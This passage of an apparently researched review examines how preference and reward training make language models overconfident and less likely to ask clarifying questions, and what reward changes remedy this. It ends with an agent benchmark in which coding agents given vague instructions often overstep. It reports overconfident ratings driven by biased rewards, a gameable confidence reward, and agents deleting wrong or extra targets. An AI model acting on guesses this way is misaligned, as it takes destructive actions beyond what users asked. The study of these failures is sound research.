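| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
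| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

The effect of the uncorrected reward is clearest in the control version. It got 50.3% of the questions right on counting objects, with an error of 0.497, and 10.46% right on school mathematics, with an error of 0.8954. In both cases the error equals the share of wrong answers, as it would for a model that rated every answer 10 out of 10. PPO-M used the same starting model, algorithm and requests for ratings, and differed only in its reward model. It had a lower error on all six tests, which is good evidence that a biased reward can cause overstated confidence.

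The evidence about ordinary PPO is weaker. Leng and colleagues write that PPO made calibration worse than supervised training alone, but in their table the calibration error rose on two of the six tests and fell on four. When Llama wrote out its reasoning first, the error fell on five of the six. For Mistral without written reasoning, the error rose on five, but always by less than two percentage points.

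Llama's calibration error fell mainly because its accuracy improved. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, ordinary PPO raised Llama's average confidence on all six tests, by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and its accuracy on five of them. Someone who looked only at the calibration error would see an improvement and miss the rise in confidence.

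The two corrections mostly lowered the model's ratings without making them more informative. Leng and colleagues measured how often a right answer had a higher rating than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over the six tests, Llama scored 0.55 after supervised training, 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.54 with PPO-C. On the misconceptions test, the model tended to give a rating of 10 after ordinary PPO and 9 after PPO-M. A version of the correction for DPO did better, raising the six-test average for Mistral from 0.55 to 0.61.

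PPO-C's reward also isn't a proper scoring rule. It is linear in $s$, so a model maximizes it by stating 10 when a response's expected score is above average and 0 when it is below. Stating 6 is never the best choice, even for an answer with a 60% chance of being right. A long enough training run could therefore replace constant 10s with a mixture of 10s and 0s, although this didn't happen in these short runs.

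Correcting the reward did little harm to the models' general usefulness. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, Llama scored 7.34 after supervised training and 8.00 after ordinary PPO, compared with 8.05 and 7.87 after the corrected versions, PPO-M and PPO-C. So, at least for stated confidence in small models, most of the benefit of helpfulness training doesn't depend on rewarding overconfidence.

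### Wording

Most users never ask for a confidence rating, so the wording of an answer matters more to them. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues gave nine chat models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families 284 multiple-choice questions with 49 different instructions. When the instructions didn't ask the models to explain their answers or express confidence, at most 5% of answers contained a hedge or an emphatic phrase, and the rest were plain statements such as "The answer is (A)". With the other instructions, most of which asked the models to convey how certain they were, 20% of answers contained emphatic phrases and 14% contained hedges.

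The researchers then compared three versions of GPT-3, one with only pretraining, one with supervised training and one with RLHF. They also compared the pretrained LLaMA-2 models with the finished chat models. The versions without RLHF produced more hedges than emphatic phrases, while those with it did the reverse.

This result seems to conflict with the preference data, where raters did not prefer emphatic phrases. The instructions may explain the difference. Many required either a hedge or an emphatic phrase, so a model that had learned only to avoid hedges would have had to use an emphatic phrase. Without such instructions, the same model would make a plain statement, as the chat models nearly always did, which fits a bias against expressing doubt. Plain statements still convey confidence, since Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on them about as much as on emphatic ones.

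The comparison isolates the effect of RLHF better for GPT-3 than for LLaMA-2. The LLaMA-2 chat models went through both supervised training and RLHF, so either stage could have changed their wording. The GPT-3 versions separate the stages, but OpenAI could have changed other things between releases. All of these models are also several generations old.

### Token probabilities

A model could learn to write "I am certain" without changing the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that wording and probabilities are separate. When they raised the temperature to its maximum, which can correct overconfident token probabilities, the models still used more emphatic phrases than hedges.

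OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the best-known evidence on token probabilities. It plots the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and again after further training. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the further training made its calibration worse. But the two versions were equally accurate on average on the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tested. If the same was true of the questions behind the plots, the further training made the probabilities less reliable without changing how often the model was right.

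OpenAI withheld details of the training method and data, so outsiders can't tell which part of the training was responsible. Although the model is now old, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites the finding for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when accuracy improves. Instruction tuning is another name for the supervised stage, so the claim is that both that stage and preference training cause the damage.

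*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the pretrained Mistral 7B with two versions trained further, one with supervised training alone and one with supervised training followed by DPO. It measures confidence after grouping answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

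That pattern fits the earlier argument about loss of spread, because supervised training keeps the kind of loss function used in pretraining, while DPO replaces it with one that doesn't preserve proportions. The result is more specific than the GPT-4 plots because it points to preference training rather than to everything that happens after pretraining. But although the study is recent, its model dates from 2023, and one family of small models can't show how large the effect is in current products. Repeating the comparison on those products would require their intermediate versions, which companies rarely release.

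### Asking questions

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied whether a model checks what the other person means, whereas the measurements so far concern how sure it is or sounds. They took transcripts of people giving emotional support, teaching English or asking for donations to charity. For each message these people sent, the researchers gave a model the preceding conversation and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labeled the human and model messages.

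They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments, all of which a careful listener uses. A clarifying question checks what the speaker meant, as when a student compares her role as class leader to a president's or mayor's and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up question asks for more about something already understood, and an acknowledgment signals understanding. Follow-up questions matter here too, because asking about a missing detail can complete an underspecified request.

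GPT-3.5 was on average 77.5% less likely than people to do any of these things in a message. In the emotional support conversations, people asked a clarifying question in about 3% of their turns, and GPT-3.5 never did. Shaikh and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing models at different stages of training. The table gives results for two versions of Mistral on the emotional support conversations.

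| Share of turns | People | Supervised version | Version with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgment | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that supervised training doesn't improve this behaviour and that preference training erodes it. The table supports that for follow-up questions, which became less common. Acknowledgments, however, became more common, and the combined share of the three rose from about 33% to 36%. Clarifying questions also rose, although they were so rare in both versions that the difference could easily be chance. But agreement with the human helpers about when to do each fell in all three rows.

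A conversation with someone in distress also differs from a request to delete a database. The person may want to talk, and a good helper asks follow-up questions even when nothing is unclear. A model that asks fewer of these questions after training might be worse at emotional support but no more likely to guess what "staging" means.

As a possible remedy, Shaikh and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an improved prompt. It then asked follow-up questions in 42% of turns, up from 11% and well above the human rate, and clarifying questions in about 1%. But the timing of these questions matched that of the human helpers no better than chance.

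The evidence that preference training makes models ask fewer clarifying questions is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes them express more confidence. Kirichenko and colleagues' results for Tülu 3 even suggest the opposite, since that model generally abstained more after preference training than before.

### Other differences between the stages

A finished assistant differs from a pretrained model in its training text and prompt format as well as its preference training. Its prompts use a chat format, in which the model replies to a user as the assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in this format. Such models often begin with "Sure" or "Certainly", so the probability of the first token may be a poor guide to the answer that follows. Someone who compares first-token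 probabilities before and after training could mistake a change in how replies begin for a change in the model's beliefs.

The format can affect confidence in another way. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a 2026 finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. The answer and the model's knowledge are the same in both cases, so part of the apparent damage from training may depend on whose turn the answer appears in. Helpfulness training may still be a cause, because it also teaches a model to treat the assistant's turns as its own, but the finding makes raters' dislike of hedges a less complete explanation.

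Ratings that a model states in words or numbers are even more sensitive to the setup. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) used several methods to ask three chat models how confident they were. When Claude 3 Sonnet answered college physics questions and rated its confidence in each answer, its calibration error was 37 points. When it estimated beforehand, in a separate prompt, how many of ten such questions it could answer, the error was 2 points. Its accuracy was nearly the same in both cases, at 52% and 51%. On high-school biology, though, the separate prompt raised the error from 2 points to 11. By comparison, ordinary PPO changed Llama's error by at most 4 points in the table above.

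Xu and colleagues also told the models to answer as an expert or as a layman. The models stated higher confidence as experts, although their accuracy was similar in both roles. Helpfulness training could likewise raise a model's confidence ratings without making it more accurate, by teaching it to play a knowledgeable assistant. The ratings would then rise even if the model's token probabilities stayed the same.

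Another limitation is that nearly all the multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems in these studies have a single intended reading, so, like Cash and colleagues' tasks, they don't test doubt about what a request means. Suppose a model rates its confidence in "Scarlett Johansson voiced the snake" at 6 out of 10 before preference training and 10 afterwards. It may have become more confident about the cast of the 2016 film, or it may have stopped allowing for the possibility that the question is about the 1967 one. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by giving both versions of the model the original question and a rewording that names the film. If the rating rose only for the original question, training would have changed how the model treats the ambiguity.

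## What happens when the reward is changed

Researchers can avoid the problems of comparing public versions of a model by training several copies themselves and changing little besides the reward or the training data. If the copies then behave differently, the change is probably the cause. Leng and colleagues did this by correcting a reward model, and the trained model's stated confidence fell. Other researchers have changed the reward for abstaining, asking for clarification or listing several readings.

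### Rewards for correct answers

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A model earned one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply, including "I don't know".

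After this training, the models almost never abstained, even when a problem had no answer. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models ended at 1% or less. A correctness reward can therefore remove abstention without any human raters. However, the four models' average abstention rates were only 0% to 20% before this training, because pretraining or earlier fine-tuning had already left them inclined to answer.

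Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. Another model, o3-mini, made these by deleting details from ordinary problems or making them vague. In one, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must use the average of the remaining numbers to find the erased one. The altered problem omits the starting number, so it has many solutions. A model trained only on ordinary problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training on the mixture, the same model identified two unknown quantities and replied "I don't know".

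The table compares training with and without the unanswerable problems. The first two result columns show the share of unanswerable questions the model abstained on, and the last shows its accuracy on ordinary school mathematics.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems | Unanswerable factual questions | School mathematics, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% to 81% | 1% to 94% | 90% to 88% |
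| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% to 85% | 9% to 99% | 90% to 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% to 79% | 1% to 70% | 83% to 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% to 4% | 16% to 35% | 80% to 80% |

The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set.

The mixture affects when abstaining earns more reward than answering. Suppose a model estimates a probability $u$ that a problem is missing something, and a probability $s$ that it can solve the problem if nothing is missing. The expected reward is then $(1-u)s$ for answering and $u$ for saying "I don't know". With $u = 0.3$ and $s = 0.4$, answering earns 0.28 on average and abstaining earns 0.30, so the model should abstain. If the problem is plainly complete, $u$ is zero, and even a wild guess is worth at least as much as abstaining. The new reward therefore favours noticing when a question is incomplete, but it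 still favours guessing when a question is complete but hard.

Shi and colleagues conclude from the results on factual questions that the models, which had trained only on mathematics, learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. These results are weak evidence for that, because none of the factual questions had an answer (one was "where are all aliens located?") and all the answerable tests were mathematical. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. The training problems also had flaws. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged that o3-mini had made a properly unanswerable problem only 87% of the time, so the reward sometimes penalised a model for solving a solvable problem.

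### Rewards for accurate confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) kept the reward for correct answers and added one for accurate confidence. They started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had only been pretrained, so helpfulness training played no part in the results. They also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Their main training set contained 20,000 questions that require facts from two different paragraphs. For a third of the questions they removed one of these paragraphs from the prompt, and for another third they removed both. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $o$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

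$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score. A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.84 at 60%, while a wrong one loses 0.81 at 90% and 0.36 at 60%. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states $p$ as its confidence, its expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability accurately. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns nothing.

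Damani and colleagues prove that combining the correctness reward with a proper scoring rule works if the rule's penalty is bounded. The logarithmic score's penalty has no upper limit. If it replaces the Brier score, a calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence has a reward of 0, so training would favor the wrong answer.

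| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error on the training task and lowered accuracy by about one point. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, accuracy was again almost the same under both rewards (72.7% and 72.9%), but calibration error was 0.10 with the Brier term and 0.26 without it.

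Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but their table supports this only for the datasets the model wasn't trained on. On the training task, the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose by 23 points, though stated confidence rose too. After training with the correctness reward, the calibration error and the Brier score both equal the share of wrong answers, on the training task and on the other datasets. This suggests, as with Leng and colleagues' control model, that the model rated every answer 100%. If the pretrained model was overconfident at every level, its average rating was about 93%. The correctness reward thus seems to have raised stated confidence to the maximum, although the researchers didn't ask for a rating during that training.

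Prompting the model differently fixed little of this. When the researchers told the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before rating an answer, its error on the training task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. The two models had also seen different prompts during training, so the reward isn't quite the only difference between them. A separate model trained to predict which answers were right did almost as well as the combined reward, with an error of 0.07 on the training task and 0.24 elsewhere, but a developer would have to run two large models.

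Neither reward pays for asking, so a model that lacks a paragraph can only lower its rating.

### Judging a question by the conversation that follows

In theory, a rater who sees only one turn may reject a clarifying question because its benefit comes later. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models presuppose one reading. They propose that raters reply to the question, see the model's next answer and only then choose. They simulated the raters with language models. For "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", their method would work like this:

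1. A model that has learned from examples to ask questions writes six candidate questions, such as "Which film do you mean?"
2. The researchers create one simulated user for each accepted answer, so one wants Scarlett Johansson and the other wants Sterling Holloway.
3. Each simulated user replies to each candidate question, for example with "the 2016 one".
4. Another model reads the exchange and gives each user a final answer.
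5. The candidate's score is the share of users who received the answer they wanted. "Which film do you mean?" can score 1, while the direct answer "Scarlett Johansson" scores 0.5. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.
6. The scores decide which response in each pair counts as preferred, and the model trains on the pairs with DPO.

For comparison, the researchers used an existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, to rank the same candidate questions. The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 AmbigQA questions. F1 combines the share of wanted answers that the model gave with the share of its answers that someone wanted.

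| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, ranked by single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, ranked by final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by final answers improved all three models by at least five points over training on the supervised examples. The single-turn reward model's rankings helped one model and made little difference to the others. Because both versions trained on the same candidates, this is good evidence that a single-turn reward model is poor at picking useful questions.

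All the models in the last three rows ask a question every time, and the reward model compared questions only with other questions, never with a direct answer. This comparison therefore doesn't test whether single-turn raters make models stop asking. Zhang and colleagues describe that explanation of current models' behaviour as speculation.

Other versions of the models could choose between answering and asking. After training on outcomes, Llama 2 asked for clarification on about 56% of the questions, up from 12% with supervised examples alone, and the other two models went from about 40% to about 60%. Rewarding the outcome can therefore make a model ask more, though this experiment had no single-turn version for comparison. The trained Llama 2 was also poor at telling which questions people had labeled ambiguous. Its choice to ask or answer matched the labels 53.7% of the time, compared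 with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate.

Another problem with the simulated users is that each one already has the answer it wants, unlike a real person asking a factual question. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer itself, but a reply can still narrow it down. Some of the improvement probably comes from such hints, because always asking raised scores on unambiguous questions about as much as on ambiguous ones. Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions rose from 25.4 to 38.3, although there was nothing to clarify. The advantage over the single-turn reward model was also larger on unambiguous questions (about 7 points) than on ambiguous ones (2.5 to 5 points). A model trained this way may partly learn to ask questions that get the user to supply the answer.

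### Rewards for asking

Li and colleagues reward asking more directly. The signal described earlier, which adds or subtracts 0.3 depending on whether the model asked and whether the query was ambiguous, teaches a model when to ask. Their other signal concerns how to ask, and measures how much the user's reply helps:

$$\text{IG} = \ln P_{\text{ref}}(\text{right answer} \mid \text{with reply}) - \ln P_{\text{ref}}(\text{right answer} \mid \text{without reply})$$

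Here $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives to the correct answer. For example, a user might ask about a company's operating loss carryforward when the accompanying table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?", the user replies "I'm asking about the operating loss carryforward", which adds nothing, so the gain is about zero. If the model asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user replies "as of December 31, 2019". If that reply raises the probability of the correct figure from 0.4 to 0.9 (invented numbers), the gain is $\ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81$. The researchers multiply the gain by 0.3, so the question adds 0.24 points to the reward for the final answer.

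They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o playing a user who knows what they meant to ask. They removed the signals separately and together to see what each contributed. The score in the last column measures how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct answer.

| Reward | Asked, ambiguous queries | Asked, clear queries | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
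| None (supervised examples only) | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Final answer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Final answer and information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Final answer and bonus for when to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The second row is the most relevant to cause. The model could ask questions, the conversation continued after it asked, and the reward depended on the final answer, so asking about an ambiguous query should have raised its reward. Yet it asked about fewer than one in eleven ambiguous queries, probably because it started from a model that never asked. Training samples several attempts at each query and strengthens the better ones, so it can't strengthen asking if none of the attempts contains a question. The amplification formula predicts the same difficulty when the starting probability is tiny. A reward that only permits asking may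 therefore change little in a model that has learned not to ask.

The information gain has the same limitation, since it can reward only questions that the model asks. The bonus gets around this by penalising attempts that don't contain a question when the query is ambiguous. It also improved the questions. Without it, the model more often answered its own question or restated the query without asking anything. Freezing the copy that measures the gain also mattered. When the model in training measured the gain instead, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous queries and its answer score fell to 0.607.

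These figures come from a single training run for each version. Li and colleagues also tested the trained model on two sets of factual questions it had not trained on. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in one set and 9.4% in the other, which they present as restraint. But the second set is NQ Open, the source of AmbigQA, and more than half of its questions are ambiguous by AmbigQA's labels, so 9.4% is low. Much of what the model learned about when to ask may therefore apply only to financial tables.

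*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) uses a more detailed reward. A language model removes details from complete questions and lists what it removed. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain becomes "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" The list contains his age, his medical history, the sudden onset and the ECG details.

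At each turn before the last, a judge model compares the reply with the list. The model being trained earns 1 point for a question that covers every missing item and 0.8 for one that covers only some. It loses 0.8 for a question that covers none and 2 for answering early. On the last turn, it earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and loses 2 for asking another question. Zhao and colleagues report that this training improved accuracy, coverage of the missing items and the efficiency of conversations, including in subjects the model had not trained on.

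The reward requires a list of the missing details for every training question, whereas Li and colleagues need only a correct answer and a label for whether the query is ambiguous. It also gives the model no credit for answering straight away, because an answer before the last turn always loses 2 points. That penalty makes sense when every training question is missing details, but many requests in ordinary use are complete, so the researchers separately measured how often the model answered clear tasks without asking for clarification.

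Showing a model examples of good questions, instead of changing the reward, has had mixed results. The supervised model in Li and colleagues' experiment never asked a question, even though its training examples included clarifying conversations. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that supervised examples slightly lowered performance on professional writing tasks, such as a mathematics plan for seven-year-olds. The recommended procedure and the required format were hidden from the model, but it could ask a simulated user up to five questions before GPT-4o wrote the text. On a checklist of requirements, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.50 without training, 0.46 after supervised examples and 0.65 after reinforcement learning that rewarded questions about the hidden material.

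The checklist came from the same hidden format that the questions could uncover, so the trained model had in effect learned to find out how its work would be marked. It is reasonable to ask a client about this, but the improvement might be smaller in a task where nobody has written down the requirements. Three human judges compared 30 pairs of outputs from this model and OpenAI's o3-mini, and preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20%. Huang and colleagues had told them to favour questions that would inspire a brainstorming session, which isn't the same as clarifying what someone meant.

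Supervised examples sometimes work. Zhang and colleagues' supervised models learned to ask clarifying questions and scored four to eight points higher than the versions that always answered. Whether examples work probably depends on how many of them contain clarifying questions and how similar the later task is to the examples.

### Listing the readings

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) train a small model, Qwen3 4B, to state each plausible reading of a request with its own answer, so the user can pick the intended result without first answering a clarifying question. For "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should write one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers.

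When a request has several correct answers, the reward is recall, the share of those answers the model gives. A model that gives one of the two film queries gets 0.5, and a model that gives both gets 1. When there is only one correct answer, the reward is precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, so adding an unnecessary second reading halves the reward. The training data needs only the set of correct answers, which can come from annotators who disagreed with each other. Saparina and Lapata report that models trained this way cover more of the valid answers than the methods they compared them with, and that human judges found the stated readings meaningful.

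The theory predicted that a model would list the readings if the grader accepted more than one, but this also depends on how many of the training requests are ambiguous. Suppose a model can't tell whether a request has one or two correct answers. If the chance of two is $a$, listing both scores $a + 0.5(1-a)$ on average and giving one scores $0.5a + (1-a)$, so listing both is better when $a$ is above 0.5. Saparina and Lapata repeated ambiguous examples until they made up three-quarters of the training data, although only 11% of the training questions in one of their original datasets were ambiguous. A model that learned the higher rate would tend to list too many readings in ordinary use.

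Recall also doesn't penalize extra answers to ambiguous requests, so a model can pad its list without losing reward. The researchers expect at most five readings per request and suggest that clarifying questions may suit requests with more. An agent can use this method to search a film database, where running both queries does no harm, but not to delete staging data, because the user has to choose which set to delete beforehand.

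### What the remedies cost

The most obvious drawback is needless questions. Li and colleagues' fully trained model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous queries and about 26% of clear ones. Only about 16% of the queries in that dataset are ambiguous, so out of 100 queries, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. Roughly three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. The information gain may encourage this, because it can add up to 0.6 points for a helpful reply, twice the penalty for asking about a clear query, although the training algorithm rescales the two signals separately.

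An unnecessary question matters more to some users than to others. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, point out that some users want speed and others want care, and that an ambiguous sentence often has one dominant reading. For example, "She's from Boston" rarely means Boston, Georgia. They therefore give a system a fixed budget, such as questions on 10% of requests, and measure how much its answers improve when it chooses which requests to ask about. As with the snake question, asking helps only when the doubt is about what the user means and the system knows the facts.

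They also show that the benefit of asking depends on how the possible readings of a question are weighted. When every reading counted equally, clarifying raised GPT-3's accuracy from 22.7% to 40.8%. When readings were weighted by how people had originally understood the question, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 61.8%. The improvement shrinks from 18 points to 10 because a model that answers the common reading is already right for most people. Zhang, Knox and Choi trained with one simulated user for each possible answer, which gives a rare reading the same weight as the common one. A model trained this way will ask more often than real users need.

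Training on unanswerable problems can also make models less helpful on answerable ones. When Shi and colleagues made half of the training problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 95% of unanswerable questions, but its average accuracy on answerable mathematics fell from about 55% to 45%. Llama's fell from 36% to 25%. They don't report how many of the lost answers became "I don't know" and how many became mistakes, and the models also had fewer answerable problems to learn from.

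### Why a remedy doesn't identify the cause

Training can both produce and remove the behaviour. When researchers rewarded only correct answers, models abstained less and stated near-total certainty. When researchers rewarded abstaining, calibrated ratings, useful questions or lists of possible interpretations, the models did more of each.

Rewarding a model for asking clarifying questions could make it ask more of them regardless of what had kept it from asking before. The success of this remedy therefore doesn't show whether raters, supervised examples or pretraining caused the problem. Experiments that create the problem are more informative, and the clearest ones here rewarded correctness and didn't use human preferences.

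The direct evidence on helpfulness training is still mostly Leng and colleagues' result on stated confidence. None of these experiments compared a model trained on people's choices between answers and clarifying questions with a copy trained on the choices the same people made after seeing the rest of the conversation. The models were also small, mostly 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the simulated users always cooperated. Commercial models are far larger and are usually trained in several ways.

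Shi and colleagues gave the same training on correct answers to two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, one straight from pretraining and one already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Afterward, the first abstained on 1% of the unanswerable word problems and the second on 8%. This is a small hint about how the training stages combine, since the earlier fine-tuning did not leave the second model more inclined to guess than the first.

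## Tests of agents given incomplete instructions

A chatbot that misreads a request gives one wrong answer, but an agent bases later steps on its guess. Suppose an agent takes "the old staging data" to mean tables in the test environment. It lists those tables, sorts them by date, deletes the oldest and switches off the job that refills them. If the user meant the loading area, all of these steps are wrong, even though each follows from the one before and none produces an error message.

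Small doubts also add up. If a job depends on $n$ independent assumptions, each right with probability $p$, the probability that all of them are right is $p^n$. For ten assumptions that are each 95% likely to be right, that is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. An agent that asks only when it is less than 90% sure of an assumption would never ask during this job, yet it would have about a 40% chance of getting something wrong.

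Real assumptions are rarely independent. If a single misreading of "staging" would cause all ten errors, the chance that everything is right is 95%, though a misreading then ruins the whole job. Agents also notice and correct some of their mistakes. The 60% is therefore an illustration of how risks accumulate, not an estimate of any real agent's success rate. Verification helps more than one might expect because it makes every assumption more likely to be right. If checks catch and correct half of the wrong assumptions, the chance that all ten are right rises from 60% to 78%.

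### Vague instructions for routine operations

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle vague instructions in operations work, which means maintaining software already in use. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 jobs, such as rolling back a release or silencing an alert, each based on a public incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour. The cases they cite include one at PocketOS, where an agent reportedly deleted the company's production database during a staging task.

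Each job has one fully explicit instruction, written by hand, and 31 others derived from it by swapping phrases, for a total of 2,208 instructions. The instructions vary in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels) and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels).

One of the jobs is to delete a stale branch, a separate line of work on a program's code that nobody needs any more. The wording in this table is invented to illustrate the three scales.

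| What varies | Clearest or safest version | Vaguest or riskiest version |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Delete the branch" | "Deal with the leftover branch before release" |
| Target | "login-test-old" | "the old one" |
| Stakes | In a private practice repository | In the shared repository behind the live service |

The repository stays the same in all 32 versions. Suppose it contains three old branches and the user wants to delete only login-test-old. After each run, a program compares the repository with its earlier state. The run is a safe success if login-test-old is gone and nothing else has changed. If the agent deleted a colleague's branch, it acted on a wrong target. If it ran a command that deletes every old branch, it exceeded the scope of the request, even though login-test-old was among them. Ji and colleagues count either mistake as overstepping. They ran the agents in isolated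 containers and turned off all requests for confirmation, so the agents could act on a guess without approval.

They tested five combinations of harness and model. The table gives percentages of all runs, except in the fourth column, which is calculated from the second and third.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of runs in which the agent acted | Asked |
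|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

The study's headline figure is that agents violated a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. That is how Ji and colleagues put it in their abstract, but in their introduction they write "acted runs", and only this version matches their results. Out of all runs, agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3%. In most of the remaining runs without a safe success, the agent asked a question, refused, or stopped after an analysis or a plan. (Another of the published columns, for runs in which the agent changed nothing, must contain an error, because adding it to the safe successes and oversteps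 gives 115% to 121%.)

DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps, because it acted in 83% of runs and rarely asked questions. A benchmark that counted only finished jobs would rank it first.

The precision of the target mattered most. Among runs in which an agent acted, safe successes fell from 67.9% when the instruction named the target exactly to 8.6% when it was vaguest, while actions on a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Much of this follows from the design, since "the old one" could mean any of several old branches, and an agent that acts anyway can be right only by luck. The more revealing result is that agents still acted on about 60% of the vaguest instructions, compared with 71% of the most precise ones. Even when the target was named exactly, nearly a third of the actions overstepped, mostly because they were too broad.

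Agents acted almost as often when the stakes were higher, in 64.0% of runs where a mistake would affect a shared or live system and 65.5% where it would be contained. By the earlier decision rule, asking becomes more worthwhile as the harm from a mistake grows, so they should have acted less often when the stakes were higher. But the test may understate the agents' caution. Only the wording signalled the higher stakes, and an agent that inspected the files would have found the same ones either way. The instructions with a less clear action also contained hints of a live system, and the share of runs in which agents acted fell from 72.3% to 58.5% as the action became less clear. Claude Code with Haiku asked in 42.0% of low-stakes runs and 47.1% of high-stakes runs, a small rise that Ji and colleagues describe as flat.

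Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became less precise. As the action became less clear, Claude Code with Haiku asked in 30%, then 34%, then 63% of runs, but the rate fell to 50% at the least clear level. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, whereas a very vague action leaves it with nothing specific to ask about.

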